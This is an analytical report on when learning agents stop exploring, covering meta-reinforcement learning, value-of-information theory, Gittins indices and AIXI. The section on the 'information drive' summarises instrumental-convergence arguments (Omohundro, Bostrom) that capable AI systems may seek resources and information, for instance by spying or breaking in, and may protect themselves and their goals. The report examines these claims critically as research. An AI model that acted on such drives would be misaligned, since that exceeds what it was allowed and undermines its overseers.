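# Self-limiting exploration: whether learned information-seeking stops once uncertainty is resolved

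## Background: learned exploration and the claim of an information drive

Self-limiting exploration is a pattern in which a learning agent explores an unfamiliar situation until it has enough information to act well, and then stops exploring. In a small test environment that shows this pattern, an agent starts in the bottom left corner of a five-by-five grid. One cell is a hidden goal, which is never right beside the start. The agent earns 1 point for each step that ends on the goal and loses 0.1 for every other step. It gets four runs of 15 steps, each starting from the same corner with the goal in the same place. The best strategy is to search unvisited cells until it reaches the goal, stay there for the rest of the run, and go straight back there in every later run.

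*VariBAD* (Zintgraf, Shiarlis et al., 2019) used this grid to illustrate a training method, and the trained neural network behaved in very nearly this way. It learned to search and to stop by training on many grids with the goal in different places, without anyone programming either behaviour. How far this result generalises matters for an older argument that capable AI systems will tend to seek information whatever their goals.

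The grid involves a trade-off between exploration (learning about the environment) and exploitation (using what one already knows to collect reward). The simplest model of this trade-off is the multi-armed bandit, in which a gambler has a limited number of pulls on a row of slot machines, each with its own unknown average payout. Each pull yields a payout and some information about that machine. The gambler may miss a better machine by settling on one too early, or waste pulls by continuing to sample machines already known to be poor. In this report, a probe is an action that the agent takes at least partly for the information it provides.

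Some exploration rules keep an agent exploring forever. A common one in reinforcement learning (training by reward) has the agent take the action that looks best most of the time and a random action on a fixed share of steps, such as one in ten. An agent choosing among slot machines this way still sometimes tries the worst one after a million pulls. Exploration can end only if it depends on what the agent has learned so far.

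### Two loops of learning

Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to do one task well, while meta-reinforcement learning (meta-RL) trains it on many tasks so that it learns how to adapt within a new one. The standard formal account, set out in *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Hoppmann and Scholz, 2026), starts from a task distribution, which is a range of related tasks and how often each occurs. In the grid, each task is one position of the goal, and every permitted cell is equally likely.

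Learning then runs in two loops. The slow outer loop draws one task after another from the distribution, lets the agent act in each, and adjusts the network's weights so that the agent earns more reward on tasks of that kind. The fast inner loop takes place within a single task, as the agent finds out which task it is in. Some methods adjust the weights a little further in the inner loop. In the memory-based methods that matter most here, the weights stay fixed and the agent adapts through the network's memory. RL², an early and influential example, uses a recurrent network, which passes an internal state from each step to the next. At every step the network receives its last action and the reward that followed, so the internal state can build up a record of what the agent has tried and what happened. Such a network can still learn where the goal is in a new grid after its training has ended.

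The reward in the grid includes no bonus for information. A network that never searched would seldom find the goal, and one that kept searching after finding it would give up 1.1 points for every step it spent elsewhere. Training therefore favours searching until the goal is found and then stopping, but only because the tasks differ. If the goal were always in the same cell, the network would learn to walk there without searching.

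Learning in this way fits the network to its training tasks. Zintgraf and colleagues expect that when new tasks come from a different distribution, the network will draw wrong conclusions from its observations, and the part that chooses actions will respond poorly to these unfamiliar conclusions. If an agent stops exploring and acts on its current beliefs at the right time on familiar tasks, that is therefore only weak evidence that it will do so on unfamiliar ones.

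The set-up is also no longer confined to toy environments. Hoppmann and Scholz trace the work from the first meta-learners to DeepMind's Adaptive Agent, a large generalist system. They observe that large models increasingly show adaptive behaviour that once required purpose-built training schemes, but add that without precise definitions and measures it is hard to tell how much of this is genuine meta-learning.

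### Belief as part of the state

To say when an agent *should* stop exploring, we need to describe what it knows. Suppose the goal is equally likely to be in any of 20 cells, and each possible location is a different task. The starting probabilities, 1/20 for each cell, are the prior. After the agent has searched eight cells and found nothing, those eight have probability 0 and the other 12 have probability 1/12 each. These updated probabilities are the posterior. When the agent finds the goal, the probability of that cell becomes 1. In meta-RL, the designer doesn't have to specify the prior, because the network can learn it from how often each task appears in training.

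The standard model of a single task is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for how actions lead from one state to the next, and a rule for rewards, where what happens next depends only on the present state and action. An agent that does not know these rules cannot simply compute the best course. The Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process deals with this by making the agent's belief part of the state:

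s⁺ₜ = (sₜ, bₜ), where bₜ = p(R, T | τₜ)

Here sₜ is the ordinary state at step t, such as the agent's cell in the grid. The belief bₜ is the posterior over the reward rule R and the transition rule T, given τₜ, the history of states, actions and rewards up to that step. If two agents are in the same cell but only one has found the goal, they are in different states in the enlarged model, and their best next moves differ.

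Under this description, a probe is a move like any other. It leads to a state with a sharper belief, from which the agent can expect to earn more later, and that gain is weighed against any immediate loss of reward. A Bayes-optimal agent maximises expected reward given its prior, including the future benefit of what it learns. It needs no separate drive for information, and it probes only as far as probing raises the reward it can expect within its horizon, the number of future steps that count. The horizon in the grid covers all four runs, so searching for the whole first run can still increase total reward by improving the other three.

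Two features of the model limit what one can conclude from it. First, the hidden rules stay constant throughout a task, so whatever the agent has learned remains true. In the wider family of problems where hidden facts can change, knowledge goes out of date. Second, as Zintgraf and colleagues stress, nobody can compute the Bayes-optimal policy except in very small problems. Trained networks at best approximate it, so researchers have to measure whether they stop exploring where the exact solution would.

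### The claim of an information drive

Information helps with almost any goal. A system that plays chess does better if it knows its opponent's habits, and a system that runs a factory does better if it knows which machine is about to fail. Capable agents may therefore come to seek information whatever their goals. An information drive is a tendency to acquire information across many tasks and goals, however that tendency arose.

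A tendency to seek information could arise in two ways. An agent that plans could work out on each occasion that knowing more would serve its goal. Or training could reward exploration on so many tasks that the agent keeps exploring even in tasks where it is useless. A planning agent can stop when the same calculation shows that more information would no longer help, but a habit of exploring ends on time only if training also rewarded stopping.

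The best-known arguments concern planning agents. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show certain "drives", tendencies that are present unless explicitly counteracted. The abstract lists drives to model oneself, improve oneself, protect one's goals, protect oneself, and acquire and use resources efficiently. It does not list a separate drive to seek information, which instead arises through the others. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a lecture on the paper, Omohundro (2009) explains that a system that improves its rate of learning will perform better from then on, and that virtually every system will have a strong drive to model itself before it risks changing how it works.

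Omohundro later made the point about information directly in *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), using the example of a robot whose only goal is to win chess games against good players. Like other goal-directed systems, it would want more resources and would explore to find them. Such systems would also want information, and would get it by trading, spying, breaking in or building better sensors. Omohundro doesn't specify how much information would be enough, but the same essay contains a principle that implies a limit. He argues that a rational system shifts resources among its parts until an extra unit would contribute equally everywhere. By that principle, the chess robot should stop buying sensors once spending the money on faster processors would win more games.

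*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) gave the general argument its usual name, instrumental convergence. A convergent instrumental goal is a subgoal that is useful for many different final goals, so we can expect many intelligent agents to pursue it even if we don't know what they ultimately want. Bostrom is wary of the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. He points out that filing a tax return serves many human purposes, but nobody would say that people have a drive to do it.

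Bostrom discusses information under the heading of cognitive enhancement, where he claims only that agents will tend to place instrumental value on "many kinds of information". He then mostly qualifies this claim. An agent has no general reason to want knowledge that is useless for its goals, and it may need little knowledge of its own if it can rely on good expert advice. Learning takes time and effort, and storing knowledge takes space, so an agent may prefer to know less. It may even have a goal that involves staying ignorant of something, or benefit from ignorance in its dealings with others. Bostrom gives the example of the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain.

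These remarks rely on the value of information, which a footnote in the same paper defines as the difference between what an agent can expect if it decides with the information and if it decides without it. In the idealised model this value is never negative, because the agent can always ignore what it has learned. The value is zero for information that will never affect any of the agent's decisions, so the agent has a reason not to acquire such information if doing so takes any time or resources.

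Bostrom argues that an agent would place a very high value on improving its own cognition if it had fairly unbounded final goals and was in a position to become the first superintelligence, and so perhaps to shape the whole future to its liking. He bases this on the size of the stakes and does not suggest that knowledge stays valuable once it no longer matters. He comes closest to describing endless inquiry in another footnote, where an agent that has made its 32 paperclips keeps recounting them because it has nothing better to do.

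Later work has put parts of the argument into mathematics, but not the part about information. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) models an agent that can act and gather resources in several regions of a universe. More resources can only widen its choice of actions, so it tends to take resources whenever it gains more than it uses to get them, even in regions whose condition does not matter to its goal. The agent always picks the best feasible plan, and every action has one fixed result. It therefore has no uncertainty to resolve, and the theorems cannot show that it would seek information.

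None of these papers defends a strictly unbounded information drive, which would keep an agent collecting information after it had stopped being useful. The weaker claims worth testing are that useful information hardly ever runs out for capable agents with open-ended goals, and that training instils a habit of seeking information which outlasts its usefulness.

### Why probing stops

Probing can end for three different reasons, and a small change to the grid makes it possible to tell them apart.

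The agent may have identified the task, which in the original grid happens when it steps on the goal. The posterior then puts all its weight on one cell, and no further probe could change that.

The agent may still be uncertain about something that is not worth resolving. Suppose that the far corner carries a penalty of either 0.1 or 0.2 per visit and the agent has not learned which. It has found the goal and has no reason to go near that corner. The best behaviour is the same in both cases, so finding out would not increase its reward, however many steps remain.

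There may also be too little time left to use the answer. Suppose the agent has not found the goal but stands on a cell that reliably gives a reward of 0.5 per step. A neighbouring cell holds the goal with probability 1/5, and every other candidate is out of reach. If the agent moves to the neighbouring cell and finds the goal, it receives 1 per step from then on. If the cell is empty, it loses 0.1 for that step and then goes back to receiving 0.5 per step. With n steps left, staying yields 0.5n and looking yields 0.6n − 0.48 on average. Looking is therefore better with five or more steps left and worse with four or fewer, although the agent's uncertainty is the same in both cases.

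The last two reasons overlap. If the chance that the neighbouring cell holds the goal falls to 1 in 100, looking is worthwhile only when at least 119 steps remain. The same doubt would seem too slight to bother with in a run of 15 steps but would be worth resolving in a run of 200. Resolving doubt is worthless at every horizon only if it could not change the agent's choice.

Satiation is the disappearance of probing once more information would no longer improve an agent's choices enough to justify gathering it. The agent may have identified its task, or it may have too little time left. An agent that stopped for lack of time should start probing again if it gets more time, while one that has identified its task should do so only if the task changes. A researcher who records only that probing stopped therefore cannot predict how the agent will respond to such changes.

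## Theory: when an optimal agent stops probing

An optimal agent keeps probing as long as the expected reward it gains from further information exceeds the expected reward it gives up to get that information. In very small problems, we can calculate exactly when it stops.

### The value of information

Suppose an agent must choose once between two slot machines, or "arms". The known arm always pays 0.5. The unknown arm pays 1 with probability 0.2 and otherwise nothing. Without further information, the agent takes the known arm and gets 0.5. If it first learns what the unknown arm will pay, it takes that arm when the payout is 1 and the known arm otherwise. Its expected payout is then 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6, so the information is worth 0.1.

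The general definition has the same form. Let P(Hᵢ) be the probability of hypothesis i, let uᵢⱼ be the utility of action j if that hypothesis is true (in reinforcement learning, the reward), and let Eₖ be the possible results of an observation. Then:

V₀ = maxⱼ Σᵢ P(Hᵢ) uᵢⱼ

V₁ = Σₖ P(Eₖ) maxⱼ Σᵢ P(Hᵢ | Eₖ) uᵢⱼ

value of information = V₁ − V₀

V₀ is the value the agent can expect if it picks its action now, and V₁ is the value it can expect if it sees the result and then picks the best action given that result.

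In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that V₁ is never smaller than V₀ when the observation is free. He was responding to the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why someone betting on a horse should prefer a probability based on more evidence to one based on less, if each correctly reflects its evidence. Good answered that acting on more evidence has at least as high an expected utility as acting on less. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces the idea through three earlier works: an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey, a 1931 paper on repeated bets by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson, and a 1954 book by Leonard Savage.

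The proof uses Bayes' rule to write both quantities in terms of f(j,k) = Σᵢ P(Hᵢ) P(Eₖ | Hᵢ) uᵢⱼ, a table with a row for each action j and a column for each result k. The informed agent can choose the best row in each column, so its expectation is Σₖ maxⱼ f(j,k). The uninformed agent must choose one row for the whole table, so its expectation is maxⱼ Σₖ f(j,k). Choosing separately in each column can never give a lower total.

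The two totals are equal exactly when the same action is best for every possible result. *Held-out evidence resolves follow-up measurement decisions in biological screens* (2026) proves a general form of this condition to help decide whether a follow-up measurement is worth making. The uncertainty about the penalty in the grid's far corner meets the condition, because the agent would stay on the goal whatever it learned about the penalty.

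Good's theorem covers free observations, but probes usually use time or other resources. Once these are accounted for, the net value of a probe can be negative, as *Held-out evidence resolves follow-up measurement decisions in biological screens* also points out. The theorem therefore doesn't support the idea of an agent that collects information without limit, although people could easily misread "information never hurts" that way.

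The result also holds for an agent with many decisions ahead of it. *Cheap Retrieval and Observation Credit Assignment from One Quantity* (2026) considers an agent that consults only part of its history before it acts. Consulting additional past observations never lowers the total future reward the agent can expect from its best next action.

All this rests on assumptions that Skyrms sets out in *The Value of Knowledge*. Making the observation must not change the facts that matter. In his example, from an Abbott and Costello film, Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to check that it is. The agent must also expect to update its beliefs correctly and then choose the best action. Someone who expects to misuse the information may do better without it. Skyrms shows that the theorem extends to belief changes of almost any kind, even those that come from thinking a problem over, provided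 that the agent regards the change as genuine learning. In particular, its present probabilities must equal the average of those it expects to hold afterwards.

Free information can also do harm. According to *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025), the guarantee fails in games, where an agent's actions can change how likely each state of the world is. For instance, a hostage who has seen the kidnapper's face may be less likely to go free.

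Skyrms gives a stranger case, based on Newcomb's problem. A reliable predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box if it expected you to take only that box, and nothing if it expected you to also take a second box, which visibly contains a thousand. Evidential decision theory rates an act by the outcomes it is evidence for, so it recommends taking only the closed box. If you look inside first, you will take both boxes whatever you see, and taking both is evidence that the closed box is empty. An evidential decision theorist therefore refuses to look. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, argues that the theorem's general conclusion is false because its proof depends on presuppositions that can fail. In the hostage and Newcomb cases, the agent has a reason to turn down free information, so neither case supports the argument for an information drive.

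### Which observations can have value at all

Sometimes the causal structure of a situation shows that a fact is useless to an agent, even without knowing any probabilities or payoffs. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, use causal influence diagrams, which are graphs whose arrows show what affects what, with separate kinds of node for facts about the world, the agent's decision and its utility. An arrow from a fact to the decision means the agent observes the fact before deciding. A fact has value of information if adding such an arrow would raise the highest expected utility the agent can reach.

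Their criterion depends on whether the fact could still give the agent any information about its utility. To check this, they add the arrow to the diagram and hold fixed the decision and everything else the agent observes. If no open path of statistical dependence then connects the fact to the utility that the decision affects, the fact has no value, whatever the probabilities and payoffs. Earlier researchers had established this. Everitt and colleagues proved the converse for problems with a single decision. If a path stays open, the fact has positive value under at least one set of probabilities and payoffs that fits the diagram. So for these problems, no test that uses the diagram alone can be sharper.

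Their example is a university that predicts applicants' grades. In the hypothetical cohort, race influences which high school a student attends, the school influences the quality of the student's education, and this quality determines the grade. The school is therefore worth knowing, but gender is not, because it influences none of these. Race is informative only through the school, so by the same criterion it could be worth knowing only if the predictor does not already observe the school.

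Similarly, in the grid from the background section, an agent that observes exactly where the goal is gains nothing from another clue to its location, because that observation blocks every path in the diagram from the clue to the reward. Noisy readings of the location don't block these paths, so however many the agent has taken, the diagram still allows for another to help. Whether another is worth taking depends on the specific probabilities and rewards. The criterion can therefore identify information an agent never has reason to seek, but not when the agent should stop seeking other information.

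### One probe at different horizons

To find a stopping point, we have to let the agent pull arms repeatedly, so that exploring uses up steps it could have spent collecting reward. As before, the known arm gives a reward of 0.5 per step. The unknown arm gives either 1 on every pull, with probability p, or 0 on every pull. The agent has N steps left and maximises its total reward.

If the agent stays with the known arm throughout, it receives 0.5N. If it pulls the unknown arm once, it finds out everything there is to know about it. With probability p the pull pays 1, and the agent continues with that arm for a total of N. Otherwise it gets nothing for that step and goes back to the known arm for the other N − 1 steps. Its expected total is

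pN + (1 − p) × 0.5(N − 1).

Subtracting 0.5N gives the net gain from the probe, which simplifies to 0.5 × [p(N + 1) − 1]. The probe is worthwhile exactly when

p > 1/(N + 1).

With nine steps left, the unknown arm is worth probing only if it has more than a one in ten chance of being the good kind. With 99 steps left, the chance only has to be more than one in a hundred. The table shows the effect for an arm with p = 0.05.

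| Steps left (N) | Probe if p exceeds | Expected total without a probe (p = 0.05) | Expected total with a probe (p = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.1 | 4.5 | 4.25 |
| 19 | 0.05 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| 99 | 0.01 | 49.5 | 51.5 |
| 999 | 0.001 | 499.5 | 524 |

An agent with p = 0.05 loses 0.45 on average on the step when it probes, because it expects 0.05 instead of the 0.5 it could have had. This loss is the same at every horizon. In return, the agent gets a one in twenty chance of earning an extra 0.5 on every later step, and that chance is worth more when more steps remain. With 99 steps left it is worth 2.45, for a net gain of 2. With nine steps left it is worth only 0.2, which is less than the loss.

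Delaying a probe never makes it more worthwhile, because each step that passes leaves less time to use the answer and so raises the threshold for probing. If a probe isn't worthwhile now, it won't be worthwhile later unless someone extends the agent's horizon.

After one pull, the posterior probability that the arm is good is either 1 or 0, and the agent can learn nothing more about it. Before the pull, an agent with p = 0.05 and 99 steps left would have gained 0.475 from free advice about the arm, because the advice would have spared it a 95% chance of wasting a step worth 0.5. After the pull, the same advice is worth nothing. A longer horizon makes more uncertainties worth resolving, but it adds no value to information the agent already has.

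More unknown arms prolong the search. With 99 steps and ten independent unknown arms, each with p = 0.05, the agent tries one arm after another until one returns 1 or all ten have failed. Even with a million steps it would make at most ten probes, because the number of unknown arms sets the limit. This limit disappears if the supply of unknown arms is endless.

### A price for continuing

Most slot machines pay irregularly, so an agent learns little from a single pull. Suppose each pull of an arm pays 1 with some fixed probability and otherwise 0, and the agent initially considers every probability between 0 and 1 equally likely. After s successes and f failures, its estimate of the probability is (s + 1)/(s + f + 2). The estimate becomes more reliable with more pulls but never certain, so an agent that explored until it had nothing left to learn would never stop.

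The standard version of this problem has no fixed last step. Instead, a reward t steps ahead is weighted by βᵗ, where the discount factor β is between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. With β = 0.9, the weights of all steps from now on add up to 10, so the agent behaves somewhat like one that always has ten steps left.

In the 1970s John Gittins found an exact solution. Weber, in *Multi-armed Bandits and the Gittins Index Theorem*, explains it through a gambler who pays a fixed charge for every pull of one arm and may walk away at any time after the first. At a low charge the gambler gladly plays, and at a high one declines. The Gittins index of the arm is the highest charge at which it is still worth starting. In symbols,

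G = max over τ of E[Σ βᵗ rₜ] / E[Σ βᵗ],

where rₜ is the reward at step t, both sums run from step 0 to step τ − 1, and τ is a rule for when to quit that can depend on the results so far. The index is thus the best average reward per unit of discounted time that the gambler can get from the arm by quitting at the right moment.

Gittins proved that an agent maximises its expected discounted reward by always pulling the arm with the highest index. This breaks a problem with many arms into a separate, much smaller calculation for each arm. The proof assumes that the agent pulls one arm at a time and that the other arms don't change in the meantime. The second assumption fails if payouts drift.

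We can apply the formula to the earlier arm that always pays 1 or always pays 0. The best rule is to quit after a 0 and otherwise continue forever, so the index is p / [p + (1 − p)(1 − β)]. With β = 0.9, the index exceeds the known arm's 0.5 when p is greater than 1/11, the same threshold as for an agent with ten steps left. After one pull, the index stays at either 1 or 0.

For noisy arms the index moves gradually. Weber gives its values for β = 0.9. An untried arm has an estimated success rate of 0.5 but an index of 0.7029, so the agent should prefer it even to a known arm that yields a reward of 0.7 on every step. *The Learning Component of Dynamic Allocation Indices* (Gittins and Wang, 1992) defines the learning component as the difference between the index and the expected immediate reward, which is the amount that the chance to learn adds to the index. For the untried arm it is about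 0.20. After one success and one failure the estimate is still 0.5, but the learning component has dropped to about 0.13. It is 0.08 after three of each and 0.05 after seven of each.

The learning component can reverse the ranking of two arms. Weber uses the example of choosing a drug for each new patient. Suppose one drug has had one success and two failures, for an estimated success rate of 0.40, and another has had five successes and six failures, for an estimate of 0.46. Their indices are 0.5163 and 0.5156, so the first drug is narrowly the optimal choice for the next patient despite its lower estimate. This is because less is known about it, and a good result would benefit many later patients.

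An optimal agent can stop probing even when it cannot reach certainty. In these figures, the value of learning more about an arm falls as evidence accumulates, and the agent stops probing once that value no longer makes up for the arm's lower expected reward. Because the index can be computed exactly, researchers can also compare trained networks against it.

### Settling on the worse arm

An agent can stop in this way and still be wrong. Suppose an agent with β = 0.9 has a known arm that pays 0.6 per step and an untried noisy arm with an index of 0.7029. The agent pulls the untried arm because its index is higher. If the pull fails, the index falls to 0.5001 by Weber's figures, which is below 0.6, so the agent switches to the known arm and never returns. As Weber observes, the agent learns nothing more about an arm it has stopped pulling, so the known arm remains the optimal choice at every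 later step.

A single failure is weak evidence. With the uniform prior, there is still a 16% chance after it that the abandoned arm's true success rate is above 0.6, in which case the agent stays on the worse arm permanently. The agent's choice is still optimal, because no other policy has a higher expected reward given its prior and discount factor. The agent may even have calculated the 16% risk correctly.

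If the first pull had succeeded, the index would have risen to 0.8001. A failure on the second pull would have lowered it to 0.6346, still high enough to continue, and the agent would have quit only after another failure lowered it to 0.5163. An optimal agent's stopping point therefore depends on luck in its early results, so two identical agents facing identical arms can stop at different times and settle on different arms.

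*A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing* (Rothschild, 1974) models a seller who doesn't know how demand depends on price, and treats each available price as an arm of a bandit. With a finite set of prices, a seller who follows the optimal policy is not in general guaranteed to eventually learn how demand depends on price. Later work reached similar conclusions for sellers with a much freer choice of prices. A seller can settle permanently on a price that is not the most profitable, because testing the alternatives would cost more than the seller could expect to gain.

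Brezzi and Lai (2000), in *Incomplete Learning from Endogenous Data in Dynamic Allocation*, connected this outcome to the discounting of future rewards in a general model where the Gittins index is optimal. A more patient agent tolerates more failures before it abandons an arm, which makes a permanent error less likely. But if it discounts the future at all, a long enough run of bad luck can still make it abandon the better arm permanently.

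Stopping is therefore poor evidence that an agent has resolved its uncertainty. In the grid, an optimal agent usually stops because it has found the goal, but with noisy arms it often stops while still quite unsure which arm is better. A test that checked only whether a trained network had found the best arm would count some correct decisions to stop as failures.

### When a little information is worth nothing

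So far each additional piece of evidence has been worth less than the one before, which is common but not universal. In 1984 the economists Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz showed that under certain conditions the first small amount of information is worth nothing. *Increasing Returns in the Value of Information* concludes that the value must then grow at an increasing rate over some range, unless the information is entirely useless.

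Whitmeyer (2024) explains in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information* that when an agent has a limited number of actions, each action is best over a whole region of possible beliefs. If the agent's belief lies well inside one of these regions, evidence that shifts it only slightly doesn't change what the agent does, so the evidence has no value.

The one-off choice from the start of this section illustrates this. The known arm pays 0.5, and the unknown arm pays 1 with probability 0.2 and 0 otherwise. The agent must commit to one arm, but it can first buy reports about the unknown arm. Each report is either "good" or "bad" and is independently correct three times in four. One "good" report raises the probability that the unknown arm pays 1 from 0.2 to 0.43, which is still below 0.5. The agent therefore takes the known arm either way, and a single report is worth nothing.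 Two "good" reports raise the probability to 0.69, so the agent switches to the unknown arm. Two reports together are worth about 0.031.

Whether the agent ever starts now depends on how far ahead it plans. Suppose a report costs 0.01. One report has no benefit by itself, so an agent that considers one report at a time never buys any. An agent that plans ahead can buy one report and then buy a second only if the first is "good", which happens 35% of the time. This plan costs 0.0135 on average, less than half of what it is worth, so a Bayes-optimal agent buys the first report.

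When each report subtracts 0.04 from its reward, even the Bayes-optimal agent requests none. The true answer would be worth 0.1 to it, but no sequence of reports brings it close enough to the answer to make up for the lost reward. With a longer horizon, where its choice of arm fixes its reward for ten steps instead of one, the two reports would be worth 0.31 and the agent would start requesting them. The agent that considers one report at a time would still request none, because a single report is worth zero to it over one step and therefore also over ten.

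It is less clear how often real agents face this obstacle. Radner and Stiglitz gave some exceptions themselves. Chade and Schlee (2002), in *Another look at the Radner-Stiglitz nonconcavity in the value of information*, note that the original result assumes a finite number of states and possible signals, which excludes most analyses of how much information an agent should buy. They give conditions under which the result holds more generally. De Lara and Gilotte, in *A tight sufficient condition for Radner-Stiglitz nonconcavity in the value of information*, find a sufficient condition that depends only on the kind of information on offer. When it holds, the first small amount of information is worthless to every decision-maker, whatever their preferences.

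Whitmeyer argues that the effect largely reflects how people measure an amount of information. He measures it by how far the evidence is expected to move the agent's beliefs, and lets the agent choose the most useful evidence of each amount. Returns then never increase, and the first small amount always has some value, provided that the choice is not trivial. This is because an agent limited to a small amount of information can take a one in a hundred chance of learning the full answer instead of a weak hint. In the example, that chance is worth 0.001, a hundredth of the value of the full answer. If the agent instead receives the least useful evidence of each amount, the first small amount is almost always worthless.

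An agent that can design its own experiments is therefore much less likely to get stuck at the start than one that must rely on the weak signals its environment provides. The second kind of agent can fail to probe at all for reasons unrelated to satiation. It may know very little and have a good deal to gain from the answer, but have no single probe that would change its mind.

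## Theory: wide uncertainty, long horizons and changing environments

The examples so far involved a few unknown arms that never changed. A capable system in the real world would be uncertain about far more, might plan much further ahead, and would face an environment that keeps changing. A horizon that keeps growing can postpone or remove the point at which exploration stops, and so can a changing environment, but wide uncertainty does not do so by itself.

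### How much there is to learn

Information theory measures uncertainty as entropy, in bits. If eight tasks are equally likely, the prior has an entropy of log₂ 8 = 3 bits, and three yes-or-no questions that each rule out half of the remaining tasks would identify the right one. An agent's information gain from an observation is how much the observation lowers the entropy of its beliefs. A surprising observation can raise the entropy for a while, but on average the total gain about a fixed task cannot exceed the entropy of the prior, however long the agent probes.

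This budget limits how often an agent can expect to learn much. With 3 bits to gain in total, the agent can expect a gain of at least 0.1 bits on no more than 30 steps, on average. An agent that probed only when it expected to gain that much would eventually have to stop, even if its only goal were to gain information.

Many unknown quantities are continuous, however. The payout probability of a slot machine can be any number between 0 and 1, and specifying it exactly would take infinitely many bits. In a smooth statistical model with d unknown parameters, the total information gain after n observations grows like (d/2) log n, because n observations narrow the plausible range of each parameter by a factor of about √n, and the logarithm of √n is ½ log n. For a single slot machine, each doubling of the number of pulls therefore adds about half a bit, so the gain per pull keeps shrinking but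 never reaches zero. The second hundred pulls add about half a bit in total, and the next half bit takes another two hundred.

An agent that maximises discounted reward still stops exploring, as it did with the noisy slot machines in the previous section. There is always a little more to learn, but this matters more for agents that seek information for its own sake or must eventually succeed whatever the truth turns out to be.

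### Uncertainty about every computable environment

The widest uncertainty researchers have studied in this way covers every environment that a computer program could generate. AIXI, an idealised agent devised by Marcus Hutter, assigns each of these environments a prior probability, which is higher for those with shorter programs. At every step it takes the action with the highest expected discounted reward, given everything it has observed. No real computer could run AIXI, and *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, 2017) presents it and its variants as models of rational behaviour rather than practical methods.

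AIXI eventually stops exploring. According to Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, showing this was the key to a 2010 proof by Laurent Orseau. He disproved Hutter's conjecture that AIXI would in the long run do as well on average as an agent that knew its environment from the start. He also proved that no other Bayesian agent with a fixed prior over all these environments does that well.

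Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, illustrate this with a much simpler Bayesian agent that has two actions. The safe action always gives a reward of 0.5. The risky action gives 0 before some unknown step i and 1 from that step on. The agent assigns probability 1/2 to the risky action always giving 0, and probability 1/(2(i + 1)(i + 2)) to each starting step i = 0, 1, 2 and so on. Its discount factor is 0.9, so the present step has a tenth of the total weight. Values are scaled so that a reward of 0.5 on every step has a value of 0.5.

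At step 0 there is a 1/4 chance that the risky action already pays. If the agent tries it once and goes back to the safe action after a failure, the expected value is

0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.5875.

This is more than 0.5, so the agent should explore early in its life.

Now suppose that it tries the risky action at step 100 and gets 0. This rules out every starting step up to 100. The later ones had a combined prior probability of only 1/204, against 1/2 for "never", so the agent now gives probability 102/103 to "never" and 1/103 to all later starting steps together. Even if we generously assume that the next attempt succeeds whenever success is still possible at all, its value is at most

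(102/103) × 0.45 + (1/103) × 1 ≈ 0.455.

This is below 0.5 no matter how long the agent waits before the attempt, so it never tries the risky action again. If that action starts giving reward at step 200, the agent will get half the reward it could have got from then on.

The same reasoning works for any discount factor β. After a failure at step m, no further attempt is worthwhile if m + 2 is greater than 1/(1 − β). With β = 0.9, the agent makes no further attempt after a failure at step 9 or later. The limit is step 99 for β = 0.99 and step 999 for β = 0.999. A more patient agent may keep probing for longer, but any constant discount factor below 1 leads to a last attempt.

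This agent stops probing while infinitely many possibilities remain open. Their combined probability shrinks with every failed attempt, while the penalty for an attempt stays the same, so trying again eventually stops being worthwhile. Wide uncertainty alone therefore does not keep a discounting agent probing.

### A prior that prevents probing

An agent with equally wide uncertainty may not probe at all. Leike and Hutter (2015) prove this in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* by constructing a "dogmatic prior". They start from any computable policy, such as "always sit still", and add an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy but gives it a reward of 0 forever once it deviates.

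The prior puts most of its weight on the punishing environment but still gives every computable environment some probability. As long as the agent follows the policy, the punishing environment makes the same predictions as the rest of the prior, so no observation can count against it. The agent could only learn that it would not be punished by deviating from the policy.

Suppose the punishing environment has probability 10/11 and rewards lie between 0 and 1. Deviating is then worth at most 1/11, or about 0.09, because the agent gets nothing if it is in that environment and at most 1 per step if it is not. An agent that expects more than 0.1 from sitting still will therefore do so. In general, for any computable policy and any positive threshold, however small, some prior makes the agent follow the policy for as long as the policy's expected value stays above the threshold.

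Aslanides (2016), in *AIXIJS*, reproduced the effect in a small simulated maze. The agent started in a corner and assigned a high probability to the adjacent squares being traps, where it would lose 5 points per step forever. It would lose only 1 point per step by waiting. There were no traps, but the agent stayed in its corner for the whole run and never collected a reward.

Leike and Hutter's result concerns priors built to have this effect, so it does not show that an ordinary prior would have it. But it does show that the breadth of an agent's uncertainty is a poor guide to how much it will explore. An agent that considers every computable environment may explore for a long time or never start, depending on what it expects to happen if it explores.

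### Agents that must succeed everywhere

A Bayes-optimal agent can stop exploring because it only has to do well on average over its prior. Some researchers instead require an agent to do well eventually in every environment of some class, however improbable it looks. This requirement can make an agent explore forever.

In 1985, Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins proved a lower bound on how often a player must pull the inferior arms of a slot machine. The bound applies to any rule whose total loss, compared with always pulling the best arm, grows more slowly than any power of the number of steps n, whatever the arms' true payout rates. Such a rule must pull each inferior arm at least about (log n)/D times on average, where D measures how easy it is to tell that arm from one that would be the best. D is smaller when the two are more alike.

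If two arms pay 1 with probabilities 0.6 and 0.5, and otherwise 0, D is about 0.02 for the worse arm, which implies roughly 680 pulls of that arm in the first million steps and 1,000 in the first billion. The rule can never abandon the worse arm for good, because a better arm could have given the same disappointing results through bad luck. The discounting agents in the previous section accept a small risk of abandoning the better arm. Lai and Robbins's requirement does not allow this risk, but the share of steps that go to the worse arm still falls towards zero.

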